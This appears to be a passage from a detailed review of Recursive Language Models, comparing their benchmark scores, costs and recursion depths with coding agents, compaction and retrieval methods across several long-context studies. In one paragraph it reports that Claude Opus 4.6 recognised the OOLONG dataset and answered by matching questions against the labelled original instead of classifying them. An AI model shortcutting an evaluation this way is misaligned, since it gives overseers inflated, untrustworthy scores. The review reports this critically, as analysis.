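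Moving the text into a file raised the CodeQA scores by 28 to 50 points and the BrowseComp-Plus scores by 58 to 94. Therefore, on these two benchmarks, most of the benefit of an RLM over its base model seems to come from context offloading, which an ordinary coding agent can also do. On OOLONG, however, OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder fell from 36.0 to 24.0 with the file, perhaps because Qwen3-Coder chose poor ways to process it.

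With GPT-5, OpenCode beat the RLM by one question out of 50 on CodeQA and by four out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus. Both leads are smaller than one standard error, so they don't show that OpenCode is better, but they do mean the RLM didn't score highest on every benchmark. An RLM with deeper recursion reached 66.0 on CodeQA, but no RLM with GPT-5 matched OpenCode's 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus.

OpenCode's lead on BrowseComp-Plus was larger with Qwen3-Coder. It answered 87 questions correctly and the RLM answered 67, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. The RLM scored 16 to 24 points higher than OpenCode on the other three benchmarks. The RLM therefore seems to have helped Qwen3-Coder, the weaker model, more than OpenCode did, except at finding documents.

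#### The gap on OOLONG-Pairs

With GPT-5, the RLM leads on OOLONG-Pairs by over 50 points, more than four standard errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the RLM's strength on such tasks to its sub-calls. A model that can't make sub-calls from a loop has to classify thousands of lines with keyword rules, such as assuming that any question beginning with "Where" is about a location.

The lack of sub-calls can't fully explain OpenCode's score of 4.8, because an RLM without them still scored 43.9 with GPT-5. The answer format may matter more, since a coding agent normally has to write out the whole list of pairs in its reply. An agent that could submit a file instead might do much better, because a short script can generate the list.

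### The medians in the May abstract

Besides the 26% median gain over compaction, the May abstract reports that the RLM with GPT-5 beat Claude Code by a median of 13%. It gives no median for OpenCode, although OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, ran on GPT-5. Applying the same calculation to the published scores gives a median gain of about 2% over OpenCode.

The table shows the RLM's relative gain over each rival. The coding agents had their text in a file. Zhang and colleagues report only the medians of 26% and 13%. The other figures are new calculations from their scores.

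| Rival | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Median gain | Median lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | 7% | 30% | 22% | 57,900% | 26% | 15.4 |
| Claude Code | 0% | 9% | 17% | 792% | 13% | 7.7 |
| OpenCode | −3% | −3% | 8% | 1,108% | 2% | 1.0 |

For OpenCode, the two middle values are −2.9% on BrowseComp-Plus and 7.7% on OOLONG, which gives a median of 2.4%.

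The RLM's 13% gain over Claude Code reflects differences in both model and scaffold, because Claude Code ran on Opus 4.1 and the RLM on GPT-5. The 2% gain over OpenCode is a fairer measure of the scaffold, but it does not show that the results were three near-ties and one huge win for the RLM. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM's median gain over OpenCode is 70%, so the result also depends heavily on the model.

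The abstract's claim that RLMs "dramatically" outperform common coding scaffolds holds when the text is in the agent's prompt. When OpenCode with GPT-5 is given the text in a file, the claim holds only on OOLONG-Pairs. Someone who already uses a coding agent with a strong model would probably gain little from an RLM on the other three kinds of task.

### An outside comparison with Codex

*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) tested an RLM and Codex on the same questions. Codex ran on GPT-5 and received a question and the path to a file or folder, but no special instructions. The RLM ran with the settings from the original RLM paper.

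The evaluation uses 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. OOLONG-synthetic here covers several classification datasets, not just trec_coarse. LongBench v2 includes all six categories, and BrowseComp-Plus uses the full collection of about 100,000 documents. Natural Questions, which is new here, consists of questions with short factual answers from Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, full context | RAG | ReAct search agent | RLM | Codex |
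|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 20.00 | 65.00 | 72.50 | not run | 88.50 |
| OOLONG-synthetic | 59.22 | 45.53 | 31.39 | 64.38 | 71.75 |
| OOLONG-real | 22.45 | 13.38 | 19.06 | 23.07 | 33.73 |
| LongBench v2 | 61.00 | 50.50 | 59.00 | 54.00 | 61.50 |
| Natural Questions | 27.00 | 47.00 | 49.00 | 55.33 | 56.00 |

"Full context" did not always mean that GPT-5 received the whole input at once. When a text from OOLONG or LongBench v2 exceeded 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 read it in overlapping sections and then combined its answers. On BrowseComp-Plus and Natural Questions, GPT-5 received only a random sample of documents.

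The RLM beat simple RAG by 3.5 to 18.9 points on all four benchmarks where both ran. The RAG system used embedding search on three of them, so these results support the claim about retrieval better than the original comparison with BM25 did. But the ReAct agent, which could search repeatedly, beat the RLM on LongBench v2.

Codex scored higher than the RLM on all four benchmarks. By the same rough calculation, only its 10.7-point lead on OOLONG-real exceeds two standard errors. Its leads on OOLONG-synthetic and LongBench v2 are about 1.5 standard errors each, and the two scored almost the same on Natural Questions.

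The comparison also favors Codex because it used GPT-5 for all the work, while GPT-5-mini does most of the reading under the RLM paper's settings. An RLM that used GPT-5 throughout might have closed some of the gap, at a higher cost.

#### Transcripts and keyword rules

OOLONG-real consists of role-playing transcripts, which Bertsch and colleagues expected to be hard to process piece by piece. The RLM scored 23.07 on them, barely above GPT-5's 22.45. Its lead over GPT-5 was about 5 points on OOLONG-synthetic, which divides easily into lines. This fits the view that RLMs do best on texts that are easy to divide, but neither lead is large enough to be sure.

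Codex did better on the transcripts by revising its programs. One question asked for the last spell a character cast in each episode. Codex wrote a script to split the transcript by episode and search for spells, then looked at the cases the script had missed. It found that the players had their own ways of referring to some spells and added those to the search.

On OOLONG-synthetic, Codex often relied on rough keyword rules. When asked which user had the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 sentence pairs, it first looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never". It later added phrases such as "only one" to catch mismatched quantities. These rules must mislabel many pairs, which would spoil an exact count but can still leave the right user in first place.

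The root model in an RLM writes its own code and can choose not to make sub-calls, so Cao and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that RLMs "impose a uniform recursive decomposition strategy" whatever the task. But the standard instructions push the model towards sub-calls, which may be a poor choice for many LongBench v2 questions. Codex used its tools very little on that benchmark and scored almost the same as GPT-5 reading directly, while the RLM scored 7 points lower than GPT-5. The Apple researchers also found that the RLM often did worse than direct reading on the shorter LongBench v2 texts.

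#### Searching the whole collection

Cao and colleagues left the RLM out of the BrowseComp-Plus test because it would have taken too long on its 100,000 documents. Codex scored 88.5 on the full collection with keyword searches, close to the RLM's 91.3 on collections of only 1,000 documents. The two tests used different questions and judges, but the full collection is harder to search.

Giving Codex a retriever lowered its score to 84.0 with embedding search and 78.5 with BM25. Codex ran about 15 searches of its own per question without a retriever, but only about 8 with embedding search and 10 with BM25. The researchers suspect that it relied on the retriever's imperfect rankings instead of searching more thoroughly. An RLM with access to an index, which seemed promising in the comparison with retrieval, might have the same problem.

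File structure may also matter. On 100 of the questions, Codex scored 89.0 when each document was a separate file and 83.0 when one large file held the whole collection. With separate files, it searched less and read chosen ranges of lines more often. The six-point difference could be chance, but it suggests that an RLM may be at a disadvantage, since it receives its input as a variable rather than a familiar set of folders.

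The Natural Questions result is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues give the size of the collection as three trillion tokens, which is probably about a thousand times too high, since English Wikipedia has only a few billion words. The RLM's score of 55.33 is impossible if it answered 200 questions, each marked right or wrong. The score would match 83 correct answers out of 150, so the RLM may have attempted fewer questions than the other methods.

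### Sub-calls to whole agents

Codex has good tools but tends to classify lines with keyword rules. An RLM can ask a model about each line, but at depth 1 its sub-calls go to models without tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the accounting firm PwC, that combines the two approaches. A parent agent writes a script that starts many other agents at once. Each of these can read files, run code and start further agents, up to a default depth of three.

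They tested it on 199 OOLONG-synthetic questions, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It scored 81.36 with GPT-5 as both parent and sub-agent, and 89.77 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, they copied three GPT-5 results from Cao and colleagues: 59.22 for full context, 64.38 for the RLM and 71.75 for Codex.

Lumer and colleagues estimate the lead over the RLM at 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 22.0. The interval is too narrow because they treat the RLM's score as exact, although it also comes from about 200 questions. When the error in both scores is included, the lead is still nearly four standard errors. The lead over Codex is about 2.3 standard errors.

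Their explanation of the gap is less convincing. They write that the RLM could not run code in this setting, but an RLM works by running code. The gap more likely arose because their sub-agents had GPT-5 and a full set of tools, while the RLM's sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini with no tools. The test doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools.

The system's scores also fell at longer lengths, which the average does not show. With GPT-5, it scored between 86.7% and 100% at every length up to 64,000 tokens. At the six longer lengths, its scores ranged from 53.3% to 80.0% and averaged about 66%. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions, so the individual scores are unreliable.

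Lumer and colleagues report that both versions beat the Codex score at most lengths, "including 4M tokens". But at 4 million tokens, the GPT-5 version scored 66.7%, below Codex's 71.75%. The comparison is unsound anyway, because the Codex figure is an average over all lengths. Codex may have done much worse on the longest inputs and much better on the shortest.

Counting questions account for some of the lost marks. The GPT-5 version scored 69.33% on them, compared with 86% to 89% on questions about users, labels and comparisons. A lower score on counting is expected because the scoring rule deducts a quarter of the marks for an answer that is off by one.

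### Replacing the model's loop

In both of these designs, a model has to write a correct loop for each new task. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) runs the loop in fixed software instead. The authors' company, Voltropy, built a coding agent called Volt by modifying OpenCode. To label every line in a file, the model makes one request with an instruction and the required answer format. The software then sends the lines to a model, 16 at a time by default, checks each reply and retries any that fail.

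Lossless Context Management (LCM) compacts older messages into summaries but keeps the originals in a database. Each summary includes a reference to its original messages, which a sub-agent can use to recover details the summary left out. This deals with compaction's main weakness, provided the model detects that something is missing.

Ehrlich and Blackman compared Volt with Claude Code on OOLONG's trec_coarse questions, with inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 available for simple tasks. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt was ahead at every length from 32,000 tokens up.

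The researchers say the result vindicates the recursive approach, but they did not run an RLM. They tested a system that shares some of an RLM's ideas, and the company that made the system reports that it beat a commercial coding agent by a small margin.

They also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the dataset. In one Claude Code run, the model wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions against the labelled original, so it could count the labels without classifying anything. The averages above exclude tasks that showed signs of this. Including them reduces Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. Such recognition could affect any recent model's score on trec_coarse, including RLM scores.

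#### A direct test of a million-token window

Ehrlich and Blackman also came close to testing the popular claim about million-token windows. They had Opus 4.6, which can take in about a million tokens, read the same inputs directly, and its score fell below 20 at the largest lengths. At a million tokens, Claude Code scored 47.0 points higher than the model alone, and Volt 51.3 points higher.

The model was the same in all three cases, so a text that fits in a million-token window can still be too long for a model to use well, at least when the task is to classify and count thousands of lines. An RLM might produce a similar gain, but the gain here came from coding agents.

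### When the text arrives through searches

The agents discussed so far had the whole text from the start. In much real work, an agent instead collects information through hundreds of searches, and its own history becomes the long text. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLMs solve only part of this problem, because an RLM can choose what to read from its input, but whatever it prints stays in the root model's history. The paper's method, from a team at the University of Washington, Meta and MIT, stores the model's current context as a file and lets the model delete or rewrite any part of it.

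The method scored 59.4% on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, with the context limited to 32,000 tokens. The other methods tested included an RLM, and the best of them was a compaction system modelled on the one in Codex. The reported relative gain of 11.4% over the compaction system implies that it scored about 53.3%, so the RLM can't have scored higher than that.

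In the RLM paper, the RLM beat compaction on BrowseComp-Plus with both models. The change in set-up may explain the different result. Zhang and colleagues loaded 1,000 documents into a variable, which the RLM could search in any way. Shao and colleagues provided a search tool that returned ten short excerpts at a time, so the RLM lost much of its usual advantage. Shao and colleagues also ran the RLM's released code with a much smaller model than GPT-5.

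They also wrote ContextBench, a set of four simple memory tests, and ran it with GPT-5.4. No existing method, including the RLM, got everything right. One test gives credit only for lines that remain in the model's context at the end, which puts an RLM at a disadvantage because it keeps information outside the context by design.

An RLM did better in a test on Wikidata, an open database of linked facts. For *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) wrote questions that require following several links and compared an RLM with direct tool calling, which puts every search result into the model's context. The RLM kept the results in Python variables and used sub-calls to interpret the results it selected.

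Langlais compared an RLM with plain tool calling on 100 questions, and both methods could use the same search functions. The RLM raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 61 with the commercial model gpt-6-luna and from 60 to 74 with the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, gains of about 1.7 and 2.1 standard errors. These results suggest that an RLM can still help recent models when they get information through searches, but Langlais did not compare it with compaction or a coding agent.

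## Which part of the method produces the gain

An RLM keeps the text in a variable and can make sub-calls, and either feature could explain its higher scores. To test the variable without sub-calls, Zhang and colleagues also ran each RLM at recursion depth 0, where the root model does all the reading itself. An asterisk again means some inputs were too long for the method.

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | RLM without sub-calls | RLM with sub-calls |
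|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 24.0* | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 20.0* | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the gain comes without sub-calls. With GPT-5, sub-calls added only two correct answers on CodeQA and five on BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3-Coder got five more answers right on CodeQA and two more on BrowseComp-Plus without them. None of these differences is much larger than one standard error, and all four reversed when Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the runs.

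On OOLONG, by contrast, GPT-5 as an RLM scored 8 points lower without sub-calls than when it read the text directly, and 12.5 points higher with them. The 20.5-point gap between the two RLMs is about 2.1 standard errors, and no other gap between the last two columns reaches two standard errors. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the GPT-5 gap was only 2.5 points in the repeat by Alizadeh and colleagues.

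The CodeAct agents kept the text in the prompt, so their scores show how much sub-calls help when the text isn't in a variable. On OOLONG with GPT-5, CodeAct scored 38.0 without sub-calls and 40.0 with them, a gain of 2 points, compared with 20.5 points when the text was in a variable. On OOLONG-Pairs, sub-calls added 3.7 points with the text in the prompt and 14.1 with it in a variable. The scaffolds also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the text was kept. Still, a smaller gain for CodeAct makes sense, because the agent has to copy out every line it passes to a sub-call.

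### Why labelling needs sub-calls

The OOLONG-Pairs data includes the questions "What does IOC stand for?", "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" and "What two New York Yankee pitchers swapped wives and families?" They belong to the categories abbreviation, numeric value and human being, respectively, but all three begin with "What". A program could identify the first category by searching for "stand for". Identifying the third requires knowing that pitchers are people, and other questions might use different words for people, such as "king" or "child".

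Without sub-calls, the root model can write more rules of this kind or print the lines and read them. Printing an OOLONG input of 131,000 tokens would take about 66 rounds at 2,000 tokens a round. The model would then have to write about 3,200 labels into its code by hand, and its context window would be half full, just as if it had read the input directly. With sub-calls, a short loop can send out a hundred lines at a time and store the returned labels.

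Labelling lines with rough rules would make an exact count wrong, but it can still show which of two categories is more common. This is probably how an RLM without sub-calls can score fairly well on OOLONG while mislabelling many of the lines.

Finding a document usually requires much less judgement. In the festival run, GPT-5 found a document by keyword search and passed it to a sub-call, but it could have printed the text and read it directly, since a typical document in the collection has about 8,300 tokens. A program can likewise search a code repository for the names of files and functions.

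*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with an experiment on texts that are harder to divide. It used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on the role-playing transcripts of OOLONG-real. Both versions had the transcript in a Python variable, but only one could launch copies of itself on parts of the transcript. The version without copies came to rely on string matching and averaged 0.203 out of 1 on 650 questions. The version with copies averaged 0.320 and scored higher at every transcript length.

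That difference is more than four standard errors, but the training set-up favoured the version with copies. Training allowed only 32,000 tokens of context, and the transcripts had at least 55,000, so the single agent could not learn to read a whole transcript. Partway through training, the recursive version began printing the entire transcript into its own context, which overflowed, and it then went back to dividing the text.

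### Deeper recursion

All the RLM scores above come from depths 0 and 1, where no RLM starts another. The May version of the paper adds depths 2 and 3. Depth is a maximum, so at depth 2 the root model can still choose between a plain sub-call and a full RLM each time. The instructions recommend the full RLM only for sub-tasks that need several steps of their own. Their example code gives one RLM 500 documents and asks for the key themes. Five hundred documents from the festival collection would contain about 4 million tokens, far too many for a plain sub-call.

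With GPT-5, the OOLONG-Pairs score rose with each increase in depth, from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0 at depth 1, 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. The benchmark has only 20 queries, so the rise from depth 1 to depth 3 may be no more than about 1.2 standard errors.

Deeper recursion raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus but lowered it on OOLONG. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model scored 44.7 at depth 1, 68.0 at depth 2 and 68.7 at depth 3. The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 is 35 more correct answers out of 150, or about 4.2 standard errors, which makes it the best-established effect of deeper recursion in the paper. It also puts the RLM ahead of OpenCode, which scored 58.0 with the same model and the text in a file. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, which is 10 points below its score of 36.0 with no scaffold.

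Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors that pass down to the sub-calls. A plain sub-call reads text and replies without writing any code. A sub-call that is itself an RLM has to write working programs and end its loop properly, so each such sub-call adds another chance of error.

This explanation could also account for the gain on BrowseComp-Plus, where a failed RLM often matters less than on OOLONG. If, for example, the root model divides the input among 20 RLMs and each has a 5% chance of failing, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time. On an OOLONG counting question, one failure could lose a twentieth of the lines and make the count wrong by about 27, which scores almost nothing. On BrowseComp-Plus, the root model can still answer correctly if the RLMs with the relevant documents succeed, even when others fail.

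If GPT-5 writes better code, it should have fewer such failures. It also made fewer sub-calls in the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, on the order of ten for a simple task on which Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands.

### A replication with two other models

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested recursion depths 1 and 2 two months before the May version came out. Wang used two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In each condition, each model made one attempt at the first 20 S-NIAH tasks and the first 20 OOLONG tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. For depth 0, Wang used the plain model, not an RLM without sub-calls.

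| Model | Benchmark | Plain model | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that RLMs do worse than plain models on simple retrieval and that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". On S-NIAH, both plain models found all 20 needles, while DeepSeek missed three as an RLM at depth 1 and six at depth 2. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of six would occur by chance only about one time in 50, but the gaps at depth 1 are small enough to be luck.

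One of the failed questions may have been faulty. Asked to find "the special magic numbers for unknown", DeepSeek at depth 2 replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. RULER's questions normally name a keyword from the hidden sentence, so "unknown" looks like a placeholder that a script failed to fill in. If so, a model reading the text directly could still answer, because the text contains only one magic number, but a program that searched for "unknown" would find nothing.

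DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0.0 to 42.1 with the RLM, but this comparison can't show that the RLM helped the model understand the text. According to an appendix, the plain model had found the answers and lost all its marks for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang nevertheless presents the rise as confirming the original finding.

At first, every RLM run with Kimi K2 failed because the scaffold could not parse the markers around the model's reasoning. Wang fixed this, but Kimi still sometimes submitted a line of Python instead of an answer. In one case, the code set the count to 5, but the model returned the print command instead of the number. Such mistakes probably account for some of the fall from 86.6 to 60.0, which is about two standard errors.

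OOLONG scores fell by 8.4 points for DeepSeek and 5 for Kimi from depth 1 to depth 2. Each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points, and both falls are well below one standard error.

Wang also gives a formula for OOLONG's partial credit that is much harsher than the official one. This appears to be only a mistake in the write-up, because the harsher formula can't produce the reported score of 42.1 from 20 questions. The official formula can, with eight correct answers and one count that was off by 3.

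### What reconciles the depth results

Input length explains much of the apparent conflict between Wang and the original paper. Wang allowed OOLONG inputs of up to 65,536 tokens, but some were probably very short. The failure examples include a count of 5 abbreviations and a tally with 4 abbreviations and 3 entities. Counts that small would fit an input of 1,024 tokens, which has about 25 lines, or four per category. An input of 65,536 tokens would have over 250 per category. Bertsch and colleagues asked 25 questions about each text, so Wang's first 20 tasks could all be about a single text.

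An RLM can improve little on inputs this short. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did slightly better without the RLM on their shortest inputs, of 8,192 tokens. Both sets of results support using the plain model for short texts. They would conflict only if Wang's scores also applied to texts of 131,000 tokens or more.

The type of task also matters. Gandhi and colleagues report good results beyond depth 1, which they say, citing Wang, had "proven elusive". Their TextCraft-Synth benchmark imitates Minecraft's crafting system, where making one item may require making several others first. On the hardest tasks, with seven to nine levels of ingredients, a trained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 88% of the time when it could delegate and 20% when it could not. In both cases, the whole task fit in the context window.

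The same training produced shallow recursion on OOLONG-real, where nearly all successful runs had a single layer of sub-agents. This makes sense because an agent given one part of a transcript can simply read it. In a third test, with questions that required a chain of web searches, the average depth was 2.9 on questions a single agent could also solve and 4 on those only the recursive version solved. Depth seems to help when a sub-task has several steps of its own, unlike a request to label a hundred lines.

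By this reasoning, deeper recursion should help on BrowseComp-Plus, where a sub-RLM can run its own searches on a large document set, and do little for OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder's results fit that prediction. GPT-5's improvement on OOLONG-Pairs fits less well, because that task, like OOLONG, is mostly labelling lines. Sub-RLMs may have checked their labels more carefully than plain sub-calls did, or the improvement may be partly due to chance.

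Training could matter too. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded every agent in the tree for solving its own part of the task, while GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek and Kimi were given only instructions. The experiment doesn't include an untrained model at the same depths, so it can't show how much of the success came from training.

### A failed run

An RLM can complete nearly all of a task and still fail, as Qwen3-Coder did in the OOLONG-Pairs run where it found 8,515 pairs. It had to find every pair of users who had each written at least one question about a description and abstract concept or an abbreviation.

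Qwen3-Coder's first step was sensible. It printed the first 500 characters, split the text into lines and sent them to sub-calls in batches of 100, asking for a category for each question. In the same step, its code grouped the categories by user, built the list of pairs and put it in the required format. The list was correct if the sub-calls had categorized the questions correctly.

The model then tried to return the list by naming the variable that held it, but this failed. It checked the pairs in the second step, printed the first and last few in the third, and printed statistics about the pairs in the fourth. In the fifth, it started over, making new sub-calls to label the same questions.

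Qwen3-Coder repeated the whole process five times, with slight variations, and stopped after the eleventh step only because the scaffold prompted it for a final answer. It then wrote its own answer, which was wrong, instead of returning the stored list. Zhang and colleagues blame the model's lack of training as an RLM and instructions that they had not tuned for it.

The researchers often saw Qwen3-Coder re-check finished answers in this way. The run cost $1.12, close to the model's average of $1.02 on this benchmark, which suggests it was not unusually long. Qwen3-Coder's score of 23.1 may therefore understate how often its programs had found a good answer. In another run in the paper, an RLM did name the variable that held its 10,731 pairs.

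### Instructions and worked examples

Zhang and colleagues wrote the worked examples in their instructions for GPT-5, and Qwen3-Coder needed an extra warning against making too many sub-calls. The warning recommends about 200,000 characters per call, but its own example splits 1,000 lines into 200 calls of five lines each, which on OOLONG is only about 500 characters per call.

An OOLONG input of 3,182 lines would need two sub-calls under the 200,000-character rule and 637 under the example. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls on the OOLONG tasks it answered correctly, so it seems to have followed the example more than the rule.

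The version without sub-calls also used different examples. The researchers replaced most of the standard ones, which query a model about each part of a text, with one that searches for the words "magic" and "number" and prints the first 500 characters of each matching section. That approach suits finding a specific passage better than labelling 3,182 lines, so some of GPT-5's drop to 36.0 on OOLONG may come from the changed example and not from the loss of sub-calls.

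The May version includes a more direct test of how much advice matters, on a reasoning benchmark called LongCoT-mini. In detailed hints, the researchers told the RLM's root model to do no mathematics itself, to give every sub-problem to another model and to verify each answer before using it in the next step. They gave similar hints, without the details about sub-calls, to GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, running by itself.

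With the hints, GPT-5.2's overall score fell from 38.7% to 28.6%. Its mathematics score rose from 26% to 37%, but its logic score fell from 53.6% to 19.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model became confused when it had to follow the plan in a single line of reasoning, without a REPL to keep the sub-problems separate. The change in instructions moved the overall score by 10 points, nearly as much as the RLM's 12.5-point gain over GPT-5 on OOLONG. Differences of that size between scaffolds could easily be due to their instructions as much as their design.

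### Training a small model for the root role

If models fail as RLMs because they handle the REPL badly, training should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which had struggled in the root role. Its instructions may have contributed to its difficulties, because they give a sub-call's capacity as about 100,000 characters in one place and about 24,000 in another.

The training data came from Qwen3-Coder's attempts at 750 English tasks from LongBench Pro, a benchmark separate from the four in the main table. The researchers kept only the 1,072 runs that scored above zero and lasted more than one turn. They made each turn in these runs a separate example, consisting of the history up to that point and Qwen3-Coder's next output. They also removed turns too long for Qwen3-8B's context window and corrected the misused answer tags. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples took 48 hours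 of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip and produced RLM-Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B alone | As an RLM, before training | As an RLM, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 4.0* | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| OOLONG | 0.0* | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

All four scores rose after training. The largest gain was on BrowseComp-Plus, where correct answers went from 3 to 21 out of 150, a difference of about 3.9 standard errors. CodeQA and OOLONG gained three and four questions' worth of credit, and neither gain is large enough to be sure of on its own. The OOLONG-Pairs score hardly changed.

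According to the January abstract, the trained model beat "the underlying Qwen3-8B model by 28.3% on average". The baseline is the untrained model running as an RLM, not Qwen3-8B alone, and 28.3% is the median of the four relative gains. The mean is much higher, about 170%, because the BrowseComp-Plus score rose sevenfold from a very low start.

According to the same abstract, the small trained model "approaches the quality of vanilla GPT-5" on three tasks. It actually scored higher than GPT-5 on CodeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG-Pairs. But many or all of the CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus inputs did not fit in GPT-5's context window, and GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, which GPT-5 could read in full, the small trained model scored 32.0 and GPT-5 scored 44.0.

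## Cost, computation and running time

In their first abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrote that RLMs beat the alternatives at "comparable (or cheaper) cost per query". In the January abstract, they claimed only "comparable cost". In both versions, cost means the average API price per question, which covers everything the model hosts charged for the calls in a run. The hosts were OpenAI for GPT-5 and Fireworks for Qwen3-Coder.

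The price depends on how many tokens the models read and write:

price = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

OpenAI's list prices at the time were $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5-mini. An input token therefore cost a fifth as much with GPT-5-mini as with GPT-5. Price is a poor guide to computation because two runs can cost the same but process very different amounts of text.

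### Prices per question

The table gives the average price in dollars with GPT-5, followed by the standard deviation. The base model has no price on BrowseComp-Plus because none of the inputs fit in its context window.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.13 ± 0.07 | none | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| CodeAct with BM25 | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 1.20 | 0.61 ± 1.06 | 0.75 ± 0.43 |
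| Compaction | 1.31 ± 1.46 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| RLM | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 0.18 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.42 | 0.69 ± 1.16 |

The RLM cost about three times as much as the base model on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. On CodeQA it cost two cents less, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. The CodeQA comparison is uneven because the base model couldn't read the largest repositories, and a rejected request normally costs nothing. The base model's average of $0.13 is enough for GPT-5 to read about 100,000 tokens, while the RLM worked on repositories of up to 4.2 million. Rejected requests probably also explain CodeAct's low cost on CodeQA.

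On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM cost 39% more than CodeAct with BM25 and 74% more than compaction, but it answered more questions correctly than either. Dividing the cost by the share of correct answers gives $1.08 per correct answer for the RLM, $1.39 for CodeAct and $0.81 for compaction.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM without sub-calls had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.50. Sub-calls more than doubled the cost and produced five more correct answers out of 150, or $16.50 for each extra answer. On OOLONG, sub-calls added $0.06 per question and the score rose by 20.5 points. On the other two benchmarks, the RLM was cheaper with sub-calls, probably because GPT-5-mini processed text that GPT-5 would otherwise have processed.

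With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM cost far more per question than the base model, so "comparable cost" is a poor description of these results. It cost about 7 times as much on CodeQA ($0.92 against $0.13), 10 times as much on OOLONG ($0.61 against $0.06) and 20 times as much on OOLONG-Pairs ($1.02 against $0.05). Qwen3-Coder made far more sub-calls than GPT-5, and each one had to repeat the instructions. It also had no cheaper model to send the sub-calls to, and it tended to redo finished work.

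The CodeAct agent with Qwen3-Coder cost about $1.50 a question on both OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, more than the RLM, and scored lower. An RLM is expensive compared with a single model call, but its cost is fairly ordinary for an agent that works in many rounds.

### Two ways to save money

The festival question came with 8.3 million tokens of documents and cost $0.079 to answer. A keyword search found the relevant document, so most of the text was never sent to a model. Reading all of it at GPT-5's price would have cost about $10.40, or 130 times as much.

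A CodeQA run on the 900,000-token image-model repository saved money differently. The root model divided the code into parts, used sub-calls to search each part for clues, and used another sub-call to combine the results. The run cost $0.27. Reading 900,000 tokens once with GPT-5-mini costs about $0.23, so the sub-calls seem to have read the whole repository and accounted for most of the cost. Reading the same text with GPT-5 would have cost about $1.13, if it had fitted in the context window. Any scaffold that split the text and sent the parts to GPT-5-mini could have made a similar saving.

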